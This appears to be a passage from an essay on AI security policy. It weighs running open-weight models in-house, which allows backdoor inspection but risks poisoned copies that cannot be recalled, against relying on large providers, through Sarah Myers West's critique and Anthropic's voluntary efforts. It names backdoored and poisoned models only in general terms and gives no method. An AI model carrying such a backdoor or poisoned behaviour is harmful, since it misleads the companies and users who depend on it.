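A company that has downloaded the weights of an openly available model can keep using the same version for years, and no provider can alter or withdraw it. The company can also use methods for finding backdoors that need access to a model's internals. But it has to run the model itself or pay someone to do so, and few products make this easy. Only three of the 13 agents for which Amplifying has a business profile can run on a customer's own servers or in its private cloud.

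A company that uses an open model may download a poisoned copy, and if the model's developer finds a fault, it can't recall the copies already in use. The training data may also be secret even though the weights are public, so customers can't check whether it contained poisoned pages.

In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute concedes that most "open" AI is not very open, and that even full access to a model's data and code wouldn't make its behaviour predictable. She still considers such access much better than a closed model, and she mainly argues against leaving security to a few large companies.

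Myers West writes that for about fifteen years, many security specialists accepted that companies such as Google and Apple would protect everyone because they could afford to. She thinks this worked only where security helped to sell a product. After Heartbleed, technology companies paid for the maintenance of OpenSSL, but she argues that this kind of funding came in a crisis and never lasted. She thinks AI agents make the conflict of interest worse, because an agent is more useful the more access it has and the more it can act alone, and security means restricting both. She wants independent testing before and after release, with real penalties for companies that fall short, and steadier funding for shared software.

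The case for the large companies starts with two points she makes herself, that security is very expensive and that good engineers are scarce. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show what a rich company can do for software it doesn't own. In April 2026 Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to help defend important software, and gave government partners access. A small supplier probably couldn't have paid for either the proofs or the project.

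Myers West's best reply is that these efforts are voluntary. Anthropic chose the libraries and could stop the work whenever its priorities changed, much as companies did after Heartbleed. But her proposal for independent testing doesn't depend on breaking up the market. Governments could require independent testing of three or four dominant providers, and might find that easier to enforce than with dozens of small ones.
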